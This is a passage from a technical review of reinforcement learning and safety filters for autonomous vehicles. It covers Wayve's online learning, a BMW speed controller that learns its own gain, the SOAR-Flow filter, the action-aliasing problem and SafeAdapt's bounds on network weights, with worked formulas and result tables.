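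Wüthrich, Damle and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging RL and MPC for mixed-integer optimal control*, prove the stronger result that the MPC respects every constraint in its model whatever the policy chooses. In their design, the policy chooses from a finite list of options and the MPC sets all the continuous commands. They applied it to Formula 1 race strategy, where the MPC determines how the car uses its energy and the policy decides when to make a pit stop, so a bad policy can still lose the race.

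The proof requires that, whichever option the policy picks, some continuous command keeps the system within its limits, and that a single terminal set works for every option. These conditions are reasonable for pit stops. On the road, they could hold for a policy that chooses between a relaxed and a brisk driving style while the MPC enforces the same minimum gap in both. They would fail for a policy that decides which lane to enter or on which side to pass an obstacle, if the MPC has to carry out that decision. With a lorry alongside, a command to move left immediately may leave the MPC with no safe plan. The MPC would need to be able to reject the manoeuvre, and the proof does not cover designs that allow this.

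## Letting a car learn while it drives

Researchers finished training most of the learned policies described so far before testing them. With online learning, the weights keep changing while the car is in use. The best-known early demonstration came from the British company Wayve.

### Fifteen minutes on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a two-seat electric car, to follow a lane. (KE:SAI's 2026 paper of the same title describes a different policy.) The network received the image from one forward-facing roof camera, the car's speed and its steering angle, and output a new steering angle and a target speed. They trained it with DDPG, the algorithm also used to train half of the racing-car networks tested in the hallway.

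The network started with random weights. Each episode lasted until the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The driver then moved the car back to the middle of the lane while the on-board computer adjusted the weights, which took about 25 seconds. The reward was the car's forward speed, so nobody had to program in where the lane was, and the return grew with the distance the car covered before the driver intervened.

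The test road was 250 metres long. The table shows the best result for each version.

| Policy | Training episodes | Training distance | Training time | Interventions in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | – | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | – | 11 |
| Learned from full images | 35 | 298.8 m | 37 min | 1 |
| Learned from compressed images | 11 | 195.5 m | 15 min | 0 |

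In the last version, a second network reduced each image to a smaller set of numbers before the policy used it. The car then learned the task after driving less than the length of the road. This is very fast, but the test distance for the two untrained policies equals only one run of the road, which is far too short to measure reliability.

Kendall and colleagues relied on the safety driver to keep the car safe. Apart from the 10 km/h cut-off, they describe no software that checked the network's actions before the car carried them out. In the faster version, an episode ended every 18 metres on average, although Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes the car as "occasionally corrected by a safety driver". The driver's interventions also provided most of the training signal, because they were the main sign that the car had made a mistake.

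### How Wayve's approach changed

By the end of 2019, Wayve was training its cars mainly by imitation. Its *Learned urban driving* (2019) describes a system that learned from 30 hours of human driving and then drove 35 kilometres on two urban routes that were not in its training data. The company still wanted to use interventions, and wrote that a policy needs to learn from both demonstrations and mistakes.

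In Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, describes a later move to foundation models, large general-purpose networks meant to work in many types of car. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that the company also built a model that generates driving scenes for testing. Wayve (2026) advertises a "fleet learning loop" of training, evaluation and deployment, which suggests that Wayve evaluates new versions before they reach the road.

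Wayve's cars began carrying Uber passengers in London in September 2026. A licensed driver stays behind the wheel during the one-year trial, which covers up to 15 vehicles (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). Wayve still relies on a human for safety, but the driver supervises a trained model instead of one that starts with random weights.

### Learning one number in a BMW

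Online learning is much easier to control when the car has less to learn. Puccetti (2023), in *Self-Learning Longitudinal Control for On-Road Vehicles*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, describes a BMW 740Li that adjusted its own speed controller while driving. In the basic experiment, it learned only the number k in this rule:

acceleration = k × (target speed − measured speed)

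Engineers call k the gain. With a gain of 0.5, a car travelling 1 m/s too slowly accelerates at 0.5 m/s². If the car carried out every command exactly, the speed error would shrink by 63% every 1/k seconds, or every 2 seconds at this gain. A higher gain corrects errors faster but makes the ride less comfortable, so the reward penalises both the speed error and the acceleration. Puccetti wanted to spare engineers from tuning the gain by hand during development.

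The dissertation compares two learning methods. The model-free method adjusts the gain using a network that estimates returns, as in the car-following example. The model-based method first learns to predict the car's speed from recent speeds and commands, then uses simulated drives to improve the gain.

In the basic experiment, the car drove along a straight, mostly level road at about 20 km/h. Every second, the software added a new random acceleration of up to 0.5 m/s² in either direction. The model-free method settled after about two minutes and the model-based method after about five. Both reached a gain of about 0.5, the value an expert engineer had chosen by hand, but kept fluctuating between 0.4 and 0.55.

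Wayve's car had already succeeded at online reinforcement learning five years before Puccetti's work, which Puccetti calls the first to do so in a real vehicle. Kendall and colleagues cite an even earlier car that learned to follow a GPS path in 2007. It is more plausible that Puccetti's work was the first to do this for speed control.

The BMW learned under tight restrictions. A conventional lower-level controller carried out the acceleration commands, and the software limited how much each update could change the gain. Test speeds stayed between about 10 and 30 km/h, partly so that a trained driver could quickly recover from an extreme command. The driver was again the last safeguard, but had much less to correct than in Wayve's experiment.

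### Exploratory actions

On a real road, the random noise that makes a policy try alternatives becomes a hazard. Wayve's software calculated each new noise value from the last one, x:

new noise = x + θ(μ − x) + σε

Here μ is the average noise, θ determines how strongly the noise returns to that average, and σ scales a new random term, ε. In simulation, θ was 0.6 and σ was 0.4. With an average of zero, noise of 0.5 would fall to 0.2 before the software added the random term. Kendall and colleagues had to compromise between noise that made the car explore more widely and noise that the safety driver could anticipate.

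The same noise is more dangerous at higher speeds. If it turns the car by one degree, the car drifts sideways at 5 centimetres per second when driving at 10 km/h, but at 52 centimetres per second when driving at 108 km/h. A safety driver who can easily correct the slower drift may not have time to correct the faster one.

In *From Learning to Mastery*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a vehicle among pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the campus roads of Tianjin University. Their method has no handwritten reward. When the human supervisor takes over, the software gives the human's action a value of 1 and the policy's action a value of −1, then uses these to estimate all other values. Training took 100,000 decisions, or about two hours by their account, though at ten decisions a second it would take nearly three.

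The supervisor took over often during the first 10,000 decisions, when the vehicle's behaviour was close to random. Takeovers declined, then rose again when the researchers introduced more complex traffic after around 50,000 decisions. By 80,000, the vehicle could complete its route without help.

Li and colleagues also counted collisions during training in simulation. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm had about 7.9 per 1,000 steps, compared with 0.6 for their method, which uses a human supervisor. The danger of exploration is therefore well documented, and a human supervisor reduces but does not eliminate it. Newer experiments add a safety filter, such as the one *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) describes for an unmanned ground vehicle.

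### Updates that erase or destabilise behaviour

A network uses many of the same weights in different situations, so an update that improves driving on snow can change how the car drives on a dry road. If training no longer includes dry roads, nothing corrects the change, and the network may lose what it had learned about them, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

Training software usually keeps a limited store of past experience and mixes some of it into each update. Puccetti's model-based method kept 5,000 entries, recorded at 50 per second, so its store covered only the last 100 seconds of driving.

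Forgetting hardly matters when the car is learning a single gain, because it can relearn the gain in minutes. But a car that has learned to slow down near schools might forget to do so after a month on motorways, and the first evidence may be a dangerous approach to a school. This example is an inference, since none of the three road experiments checked whether new training had damaged an earlier skill. Other experiments have measured the loss of safe behaviour directly, while also limiting how much the weights could change.

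Puccetti observed updates that failed to settle. When the software added noise to the gain instead of the acceleration, the model-free method's gain varied widely. Gains also occasionally diverged when the discount factor was 0.95 or higher. One known cause of such failures is that the software estimates returns partly from its own earlier estimates, so an error can reinforce itself.

### Data shaped by the car's own driving

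The policy determines where the car goes and what data it collects, and this data then changes the policy. A car that begins to avoid a difficult manoeuvre collects less data about it and has less chance to improve at it. Kendall and colleagues warn that their reward could cause this, for example by leading a car in Britain to avoid right turns, which cross oncoming traffic.

The BMW experiments show how much the learned gain depends on the data. It settled at about 0.5 on the level road and rose to about 0.7 on a track with tight turns and slopes of up to 16%. Halving the exploration noise on the level road also moved the model-free result to about 0.7, although the car and the road had not changed. An engineer therefore could not tell from the final gain alone whether the road or the exploration noise had caused the difference.

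Ordinary driving is also repetitive. Wayve found that training on unbalanced recordings produces a model that drives straight ahead at the average speed, and corrected this by weighting manoeuvres more equally. A private car that learned only from its owner's commute would have the same problem, with fewer other manoeuvres to correct it with.

Kendall and colleagues point out that as a car improves, interventions become rarer and the training signal weakens. A privately owned car that needed help once every 10,000 kilometres might record only about one such failure a year.

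### Rewards that misread a new situation

Wayve's software counted every intervention as bad driving, but the safety driver sometimes ended an episode because somebody else wanted to use the road. Kendall and colleagues therefore added an "undo" command, which let a person discard these misleading episodes and restore the earlier weights.

A car in everyday use would need the same judgement. If its owner takes over to stop at a petrol station, software that learns from interventions could wrongly lower the value it assigns to driving past petrol stations. If the owner fails to notice a near miss, the software receives no sign that anything went wrong. Both examples are inferences from how these rewards work.

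A numerical reward can also favour the wrong action in a situation its designers did not consider. In one simulated experiment, Hu and colleagues used a reward that deducted 1 point for a collision and 10 for leaving the road. If a lorry swerved into the car's lane and the only free space were a grass verge, this reward would favour hitting the lorry. Hu and colleagues' own method replaces both deductions with one large penalty when it estimates returns, but under that penalty driving onto the verge is no better than hitting the lorry.

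### The tested version and the running version

Online updates can soon make a car's policy different from the one that was tested. The BMW's software could update its gain every 0.6 seconds, or 6,000 times an hour. A fleet of 1,000 cars learning separately would soon contain 1,000 different policies. After a crash, an investigator would need the exact weights the car was using at the time to reproduce its decision.

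No accident in these experiments demonstrates this danger, but it follows directly from changing the weights. How serious it is depends on what can change. For example, an engineer could test the BMW at gains from 0.3 to 0.8 and program the car to reject any value outside that range. The tests would then cover every permitted update, at least under the conditions tested. Nobody could test every combination of the 1,249 weights in Hart and colleagues' small car-following network.

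### Reasons to learn anyway

A frozen policy also has risks, because the car and its surroundings change. Puccetti notes that how the brakes respond depends on their temperature and wear, and on rust or water on the discs. Load changes how strongly the car responds to the same force. The speed controller receives no direct measurements of these conditions.

If passengers and luggage increase a car's mass by 20% and the braking force stays the same, its deceleration falls from 6 to 5 m/s², the same drop as with worn tyres in the earlier motorway example. A controller that always assumed the worst load, tyres and weather would be too cautious most of the time.

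Traffic also changes. Hu and colleagues trained policies on one simulated route for 1,000 episodes, then switched them to another that included buses and emergency vehicles. After the switch, an ordinary reinforcement-learning policy completed fewer trips, and it collided and ran red lights more often. Their method lost less performance and recovered faster, because another controller took over in dangerous moments and provided examples to learn from. But that controller had already trained on the new route, and a car in a completely new situation would have no such expert.

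These changes call for different responses. Rain or a heavy load can change how the car handles within minutes, but it may take only a few numbers to describe the effect. New junctions and new kinds of vehicle need more complicated behaviour, but they usually become common over months or years, which often leaves time to retrain the policy somewhere safer than the road.

### Freezing, retraining and releasing

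The simplest remedy is to freeze the policy before release. The cars record data, and the developer uses it to train a new version offline. Engineers test that version and release it only if it passes. According to Hu and colleagues, developers usually update driving policies this way.

If training finishes before each release, exploration can take place in simulation, where crashes harm nobody. Engineers can rerun old tests to check for forgotten skills and remove misleading interventions from the data. All cars on the same release have the same weights, so test results apply to the version on the road. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) places reinforcement learning in the training process, alongside large-scale simulation, and describes separate safety checks that run while the car drives.

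Retraining offline still leaves some of the problems. The recordings come mainly from situations that the previous policy reached, and the simulation-to-reality gap remains. Hu and colleagues warn that extra data can make a policy worse in some respects, and engineers will find the decline only if their tests cover it. Until the next release, every car running the old version can also repeat its mistakes. If a mistake is dangerous, the operator may have to restrict or stop the cars until the update is ready.

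### Adapting without changing the weights

A frozen controller can still respond to changing conditions. In the BMW, an integrator, a conventional component below the learned speed controller, adds up past acceleration errors and corrects for them. If a steady slope slows the car, the accumulated error grows until the extra drive force compensates. This requires no new weights, but the integrator reacts too slowly to cancel short disturbances completely.

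Engineers can also prepare several settings in advance. BMW's production controller uses different gains at different speeds, a technique called gain scheduling. Puccetti suggests combining the learned gains in the same way, with a gain of about 0.4 at 10 km/h and 0.5 at 20 km/h, for example. Engineers could test the complete schedule before release.

A neural network can estimate conditions from recent measurements and commands. It can take in the last few seconds of these all at once, or it can be a recurrent network, which carries some internal numbers from one step to the next. Those numbers change during the drive, but the weights do not.

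For example, suppose a car commands braking of 4 m/s² but slows at only 3 m/s². A network trained on cars with different brakes could estimate that the brakes deliver 75% of the command, and then command about 5.3 m/s² to get 4. Engineers can train a network to do this by varying the simulated car's mass, brakes and tyre grip. Fulton and Platzer's method, which rules out candidate braking values, adapts in a similar way but uses explicit models instead of a network.

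This form of adaptation keeps the tested and running versions the same, but engineers have to test sequences of measurements as well as single situations, because the network may respond differently to the same road after a different sequence. A proof about the car would also have to cover every internal value the network could have reached.

The network can adapt reliably only to the kinds of change that its training prepared it for. If the simulated brakes always delivered between 70% and 100% of the commanded braking force, its response to brakes at 40% could be wrong. Its inputs must also reveal the change. Gentle braking can produce the same measurements on a dry road and a wet one, so the network may not detect the loss of grip until the car has to brake hard. Estimating the condition of the brakes also will not help the network recognise an unfamiliar type of vehicle.

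## Online learning behind a safety filter on a ground vehicle

Engineers can keep the safety filter fixed and let the policy's weights change instead of freezing them. *Beyond Safe Execution* describes such a method, SOAR-Flow (Safe Online Adaptive Refinement), which checks every action before the vehicle carries it out. Some of the same researchers had trained the campus vehicle at Tianjin University with a human supervisor in place of the filter.

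### One cycle of driving and learning

SOAR-Flow starts with a policy trained to imitate 24 demonstration runs. A person drove these runs before the vehicle tests, passing obstacles on the left in 12 runs and on the right in the other 12. The policy is a flow network, which refines random numbers into an action, as Alpamayo-R1's action expert does. Different random numbers can lead to different actions, so the network can learn to pass on the left or the right without averaging the two.

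Online learning then repeats this cycle:

1. The policy proposes a target point. In simulation, this is up to 10 metres ahead and 3.7 metres to either side.
2. The filter uses MPC to predict how the vehicle would drive towards the target. It accepts the target if the predicted path respects the vehicle's limits, satisfies a control-barrier condition and ends where a backup controller could keep the vehicle safe. Otherwise, it looks for another target that passes these checks.
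3. MPC applies the first steering and speed command of the accepted plan, and the filter repeats its check at the next control step.
4. The software records the proposed target, the target the vehicle followed, whether the filter made a correction, the reward and the next state.
5. The software updates the weights using these records and the older demonstrations.

On the vehicle, the policy ran 10 times a second and MPC 20 times a second.

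### Which action gets the credit

Suppose an obstacle is straight ahead, a wall blocks the right, and the nearest safe target is 1.5 metres to the left. The policy proposes a target straight ahead, and the filter moves it to the safe position. The vehicle gets past the obstacle and earns a return of 10. If the software credits this return to the proposed target, the network learns a value of 10 for aiming at the obstacle.

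Targets 0.5 or 1 metre to the left would also appear to be worth 10, because the filter corrects them to the same point. The estimated values then give the policy no reason to move towards the safe target. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem action aliasing. The values are correct while the filter is working, but dangerously wrong if it is off or misses the obstacle.

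In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to cross an area with obstacles while using a safety filter, then removed the filter. Policies trained with soft actor-critic then collided in 98.3% of episodes, compared with 8.0% for policies trained with an algorithm that learns only from executed actions. The algorithms also differ in other ways, but aliasing is a convincing explanation for such a large gap.

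Learning from executed actions still did not prevent every collision, because the filter had kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the data contained no examples of how to escape one. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore created artificial near-collisions and trained the policy to copy the filter's response, which eliminated collisions in the same test.

SOAR-Flow credits the return to the target that the vehicle followed, so in the example the return of 10 goes to the target 1.5 metres to the left. Training also pulls the policy's original proposal towards that corrected target. Where the filter made no correction, training shifts the policy towards targets with higher estimated returns.

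Another remedy is to subtract the square of the correction from the reward. Proposals of 0, 1 and 1.5 metres to the left would then earn rewards of 7.75, 9.75 and 10, so training would push the policy towards moving left.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids sudden corrections by blending the policy's action with a safe controller's. The safe controller's share grows with the risk, and the policy keeps receiving a learning signal until that share reaches 100%. Like any blend, this can fail when the two steer in opposite directions.

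Estimated returns can also be wrong for targets the vehicle has rarely tried. SOAR-Flow lowers the estimates for targets the policy might choose, but lowers an estimate less once it falls below returns the vehicle has already achieved. Lowering the estimates too far could make the policy abandon good behaviour it had learned from the demonstrations.

### Predicting future corrections

A correction teaches the policy what to do in a dangerous moment, but the policy may have made its mistake earlier, by approaching too fast or on the wrong side. SOAR-Flow therefore trains another network to predict how much a proposed target will lead the vehicle to rely on the filter:

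reliance = (1 − γ) × (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …)

Each c is 1 if the filter makes a correction at that step and 0 otherwise. A reliance of 0 means no corrections, and 1 means a correction at every step. If γ is 0.9 and a late turn would lead to five corrections, c₅ to c₉, its reliance is 0.24. An earlier turn that needs no corrections has a reliance of 0. Training penalizes reliance, so the policy learns to turn earlier even if the filter could have handled the late turn safely.

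A filter's correction may be safe but not the best way to drive, because MPC plans only a short way ahead. SOAR-Flow therefore gives less weight to copying corrections and to avoiding reliance on the filter as the predicted reliance falls, so that training concentrates on the return. The filter's checks stay the same.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained without regard to the filter can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. Relying on a filter therefore need not limit performance, but a real filter can fail, which is a better reason to reduce that reliance.

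### A million steps in simulation

The researchers trained SOAR-Flow for a million steps in the driving simulator MetaDrive with each of five random seeds. An MPC controller supplied demonstrations on 10 road layouts, and online learning used 20 others.

In the table, safe success means arriving without colliding, leaving the road or incurring any other safety cost. For the learned policies, return and safe success come from tests with the filter's corrections switched off, and the correction rate from tests with them on. Cal-QL is an existing learning method. Flow-Q-only, as its name suggests, trains the flow policy using estimated returns alone.

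| Controller | Return | Safe success | Training cost | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conventional controller | 350.0 | 100% | – | – |
| Policy before online learning | 309.1 | 70% | – | 3.33% |
| SOAR-Flow | 352.3 | 100% | 0.18 | 0.72% |
| SOAR-Flow without learning from corrections | 335.8 | 86.4% | 2.26 | 4.98% |
| SOAR-Flow without predicted reliance | 341.6 | 91.6% | 1.32 | 1.98% |
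| Cal-QL | 335.9 | 88% | 6.94 | 5.25% |
| Flow-Q-only | 278.2 | 42% | 18.22 | 37.11% |

Online learning raised the network's return by 43.2 points, or 14%. The trained network scored only 2.3 points, or 0.7%, higher than the fixed controller, which combines MPC with control barrier functions. That difference is about the same as the standard deviation between SOAR-Flow's training runs, which was 2.1. The fixed controller also completed every trip safely, so in simulation online learning mainly brought the network up to the level of a controller the designers already had.

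The tests used the same 20 layouts the policy was trained on, so the 100% success rate does not show how well it would drive on new ones.

### Tests on the vehicle

The researchers then trained one policy on two tasks with an uncrewed ground vehicle. In the first, they blocked one of the two routes that the human driver had demonstrated. In the second, the vehicle had to drive a figure of eight around two obstacles. After training, they froze the policy and tested it on a 90-degree bend with two obstacles, a layout it had never encountered.

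The table shows the share of safe successes in 20 trials per task. Gaussian-DSAC is another online learning method.

| Controller | Blocked route | Figure of eight | Unseen corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed conventional controller | 100% | 95% | 85% |
| Policy before online learning | 85% | 65% | 55% |
| Gaussian-DSAC | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| SOAR-Flow | 100% | 100% | 95% |

On the unseen corner, SOAR-Flow succeeded 19 times and the fixed controller 17 times. If the two were equally reliable, chance would give SOAR-Flow a lead at least this large in about 30% of experiments with four failures in total. The policy before online learning succeeded 11 times, and SOAR-Flow's improvement over it is much harder to attribute to chance. At 95% confidence, SOAR-Flow's true failure rate on this corner could be as high as 22%.

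The figure of eight gives better evidence that SOAR-Flow has an advantage over the fixed controller. SOAR-Flow took 15.4 seconds on average, compared with 16.7 for the fixed controller, and its average minimum distance from the obstacles was slightly greater, at 80 centimetres compared with 78. To do well, the vehicle had to leave the first turn in a good position for the second, which a policy can learn to do by maximising the return over the whole manoeuvre.

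*Beyond Safe Execution* calls the tests without the filter "policy-only", but MPC still turned each target into steering and speed commands. The results therefore show that the network chose good targets, but are no evidence that it could control steering and speed itself.

On the blocked route, the filter corrected 0.68% of actions, which would be about one correction every 15 seconds at ten policy decisions a second. With the filter off, the vehicle still completed all 20 trials safely, so many of the corrections were probably precautionary.

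### What the safety theorem guarantees

As in the earlier motorway example, the barrier function h must not become negative. Here, h could be the vehicle's distance from an obstacle minus a required minimum distance. At each predicted step, the filter requires:

next h ≥ ρ × current h

The retention factor ρ is at least 0 and less than 1. With a factor of 0.9, h may fall by at most a tenth per step. The real vehicle may do worse than predicted, by up to ε per step. The theorem then gives a lower limit for h after t steps, starting from h₀:

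h ≥ ρᵗ × h₀ − ε × (1 − ρᵗ) / (1 − ρ)

If ε is zero, h never becomes negative at the moments when the filter checks it. With a retention factor of 0.9 and an error of 0.05 per step, a vehicle that starts with h at 1 has a guaranteed value of 0.39 after 5 steps and 0.02 after 10. After 11 steps the guaranteed value is −0.03, and it continues to fall towards:

−0.05 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.5

Safety is therefore no longer assured after 11 steps, or about half a second at 20 steps per second. If h is in metres, the vehicle could eventually be almost half a metre closer to the obstacle than the rule allows.

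This worst case assumes that the full error occurs at every step, always in the dangerous direction. *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) instead calculates the probability of leaving the safe region, which gives less conservative results. Engineers can also require a larger distance from obstacles. In this example, an extra margin of 0.5 metres would prevent a collision at the checked moments. Reducing the error to 0.01 per step would reduce the necessary margin to 0.1 metres.

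The theorem places no condition on the network's weights, which is its main advantage for online learning. It does require all of the following:

- The vehicle starts in a safe state from which the filter can find a permitted plan.
- The filter can still find such a plan at every later step.
- The prediction error never exceeds the assumed limit.

Like other constraint layers, the filter depends on accurate perception. The theorem also does not cover the time between checks, and a vehicle at 10 m/s travels half a metre in a twentieth of a second.

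A second part of the theorem shows that the influence of the extra training terms fades to zero if the predicted reliance does. The theorem assumes that the predicted reliance will fall to zero, so it does not prove that the policy will learn to drive without corrections.

SOAR-Flow's training cost of 0.18 means that some violations occurred while the filter was on. *MetaDrive* (2021) defines a cost of 1 for each time step in which the car is colliding with a vehicle, obstacle, pavement or building. One collision can last several steps, so the cost is not a count of crashes.

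*Beyond Safe Execution* does not identify the cause. In a similar drone experiment in *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) found violations in about 0.2% of training steps. They let the filter exceed its limits, at a penalty, so that it could always find a solution.

The costs also varied with the policy, from 0.18 for SOAR-Flow to 18.22 for Flow-Q-only. If the same filter protected all the methods during training, as the paper's description implies, safety depended partly on the policy. On the unseen corner, even the fixed controller, which also used barrier constraints, hit an obstacle.

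A filter's model can also become outdated. In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) changed the braking force and mass of a simulated vehicle without updating its shield. Collisions occurred mainly when the brakes were weaker or the vehicle was heavier than in the shield's model. Updating the shield eliminated the collisions without retraining the policy. SOAR-Flow changes the policy but leaves the filter's model fixed, so engineers would still need to update that model when the brakes wear.

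### When the filter hides a worse policy

A vehicle can drive well with a safety filter even if its policy is poor. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained a simulated drone to fly a figure of eight, a task on which the maximum return was 250. With a small penalty for the filter's corrections, the policy scored 214 with the filter and 31 without it. With a penalty ten times as large, it scored 211 with or without the filter, though it still broke some limits when the filter was off.

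During online learning, a policy could therefore get worse with each update while passengers noticed little. The danger would become clear only when the filter failed or could not find a safe action.

The correction rate can reveal the decline earlier. The filter corrected 37.11% of Flow-Q-only's actions, compared with 3.33% for the policy before online learning. The safe success rate without the filter fell from 70% to 42%. An operator monitoring the correction rate would have had a clear reason to restore the earlier weights.

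Corrections are also frequent enough to provide evidence quickly. At ten decisions a second, a rate of 0.7% means about 250 corrections per hour of driving, and a rate of 1.4% means about 500. Crashes are far too rare to use for comparing the old and new weights. Corrections tend to cluster and to vary with the route, so the operator should compare them on similar roads.

A policy can need more corrections from the filter without driving worse. Cal-QL had a higher correction rate than the policy before online learning (5.25% vs. 3.33%), but also a higher safe success rate without the filter (88% vs. 70%). Stolz and colleagues also found that a lighter vehicle or stronger acceleration could lead to more interventions while the vehicle reached its goal at least as often.

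A low correction rate can also be misleading. The filter makes no correction if it misses an obstacle, and it may have nothing to correct if the policy stops for no reason. SOAR-Flow also trains its policy to avoid predicted corrections, so a falling rate could partly reflect learning to avoid the filter's checks rather than to drive better.

Engineers can test for this by running each new set of weights in simulation with the filter on and off. *SAFTER* (2026), which describes a filter for robot navigation, reports success rates of 99.7% with the filter and 95.1% without it. If the gap widens after an update, the policy has become more dependent on the filter.

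Neither the correction rate nor this test reveals whether the filter's own model still fits the vehicle. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, monitor a different kind of barrier function, whose value rises with danger and should not increase on average. The monitor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it at each step by:

1 + λ × change in the barrier value

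The number λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. If the barrier function is valid, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 during a drive. With λ at 1 and a steady rise of 0.05 per step, the score passes 20 after 62 steps, or about three seconds at 20 steps a second. The monitor can then trigger a fallback controller, but a sudden failure could cause a crash before the score reaches 20.

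## Limiting how far the network's weights may move

A safety filter checks a network's actions but doesn't restrict its weights, so the network can lose its ability to act safely as it keeps learning. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) restrict the weights instead. Before learning resumes, their software computes a permitted range for each weight. As long as every weight stays in its range, the network provably keeps choosing safe actions in the task it has already learned. They tested the method on small grid games, not on a real or simulated vehicle.

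### How much driving networks forget

Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured forgetting with a simulated car that had to park in spaces at four different angles. They trained each network on one angle for 500,000 steps, then moved on to the next. With PPO, a common algorithm that learns only from fresh experience, success at perpendicular parking fell drastically once training moved to spaces at 25 degrees. Soft actor-critic, which stores and reuses its last million steps, kept the skill until about step 1.25 million, when new records were replacing the old ones in its store. Networks that practised all four angles in random order did about as well as networks trained on a single angle, so one network had enough capacity for all four skills.

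A failed attempt in this test could be a crash or running out of time. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, used a stricter measure, counting a scenario as passed if the simulated car caused no collision, stayed on the road, drove in the right direction and made enough progress. They updated two driving planners with recorded trips, one group of scenarios at a time, and compared the results with the version already in service. These planners learn from recorded drivers, not by reinforcement learning, but they can lose old behaviour in the same way when their weights change.

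Over 12 series of updates, one planner lost 146 passes and gained 56 compared with the version in service. Using results from just after training on each group as the baseline would have hidden most of the damage, which had already happened by then. On that baseline, losses and gains were almost equal (116 and 117). In one series, replaying stored examples reduced the other planner's losses from 28 of its 48 earlier passes to 1. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, though, even the version trained with replay scored slightly lower than the one in service.

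### A penalty on weight changes

A common remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

loss = loss on the new task + (λ / 2) × sum of F × (w − w₀)²

Here w is a weight's current value, w₀ its value after the old task, and F an estimate of how much the old task depends on it. The designer sets λ, the strength of the penalty. Moving a weight with an F of 4 by 0.5 adds the same penalty as moving a weight with an F of 1 by 1. The penalty discourages harmful changes but does not rule them out, because a large enough gain on the new task can outweigh it.

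Nolle and colleagues added this penalty to PPO in the parking test. They measured forgetting as the average change in performance on earlier tasks, from when each was learned to the end of training. This was −0.904 without the penalty and −0.764 with the best of five settings, so the penalty prevented only about 15% of the loss. They note that other researchers have also struggled to find a strength that prevents forgetting and still lets the network learn.

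*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in a larger driving model. The penalty reduced forgetting overall but left the highest share of difficult cases unsolved, at 0.396. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026), Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues added safety limits to the problem. For example, their simulated robots had to stay below a speed limit while losing and regaining legs. Existing methods generally failed to meet the limits and prevent forgetting of earlier conditions at the same time.

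### Listing states, computing a box and clipping updates

SafeAdapt replaces the penalty with a fixed boundary. It has three steps:

1. List every state in which at least one action is unsafe, together with the actions that are safe there. An action is unsafe if it has any chance of leading to an unsafe state at the next step.
2. Compute a box around the current weights, meaning a permitted range for each weight, within which the network chooses a safe action in every listed state.
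3. Train on the new task. After each update, move any weight that has left its range back to the nearest edge.

Suppose a lorry is alongside on the left, and a policy can keep its lane, brake, move right or move left. Only moving left is unsafe, so the list records the other three actions as safe. If a weight is 0.80 and its allowed range is 0.75 to 0.85, an update that would raise it to 0.97 raises it only to 0.85.

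Clipping the weights is easy, but computing the box is hard because it contains infinitely many networks. The software uses interval bound propagation, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. If an input of 3 is multiplied by a weight between 1.9 and 2.1, the result lies between 5.7 and 6.3. Multiplying that result by a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 widens the range to 5.13–6.93. At the last layer, the software uses the range of each action's score to calculate a lower limit on the total probability of the safe actions.

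That limit holds for every network in the box. But the ranges can be too loose, like the enclosures in the racing-car analysis, so the software may reject a safe box. The software searches for the largest box it can prove safe.

### Deriving the threshold

In operation, the policy takes its most probable action. Whether that action is safe is a yes-or-no question, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. Anisimov and colleagues therefore use the total probability of the safe actions. If a state has M safe actions, they require:

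total probability of the safe actions > M / (1 + M)

Dividing both sides by M shows that the average probability of a safe action is above 1 / (1 + M). The most probable safe action is at least as likely as the average, so its probability is also above 1 / (1 + M). The unsafe actions together have a probability below 1 − M / (1 + M) = 1 / (1 + M), so each of them is less likely than the most probable safe action. The most probable action overall must therefore be safe.

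In the lorry example M is 3, so the three safe actions need a total probability above 0.75. At least one of them then has a probability above 0.25, while moving left has less than 0.25.

A lower total would not always be enough. With two safe actions, the threshold is two thirds. If their probabilities are 0.38 and 0.23, they total only 0.61, and the policy takes the one unsafe action, which has a probability of 0.39. In other cases, the condition is stricter than necessary. The threshold for a single safe action is 0.5, but the policy would take that action at a probability of 0.25 if four unsafe actions had 0.1875 each.

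The software applies one threshold to the whole list, based on the state with the largest number of safe actions. It can also sharpen the probabilities before checking them, which makes the most probable action even more probable.

### Ten runs on a frozen lake

The main test was Frozen Lake, a game in which a figure must cross a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Anisimov and colleagues trained a network on one 4-by-4 grid, then trained it further on a grid with the holes in different places. They repeated this with ten random seeds.

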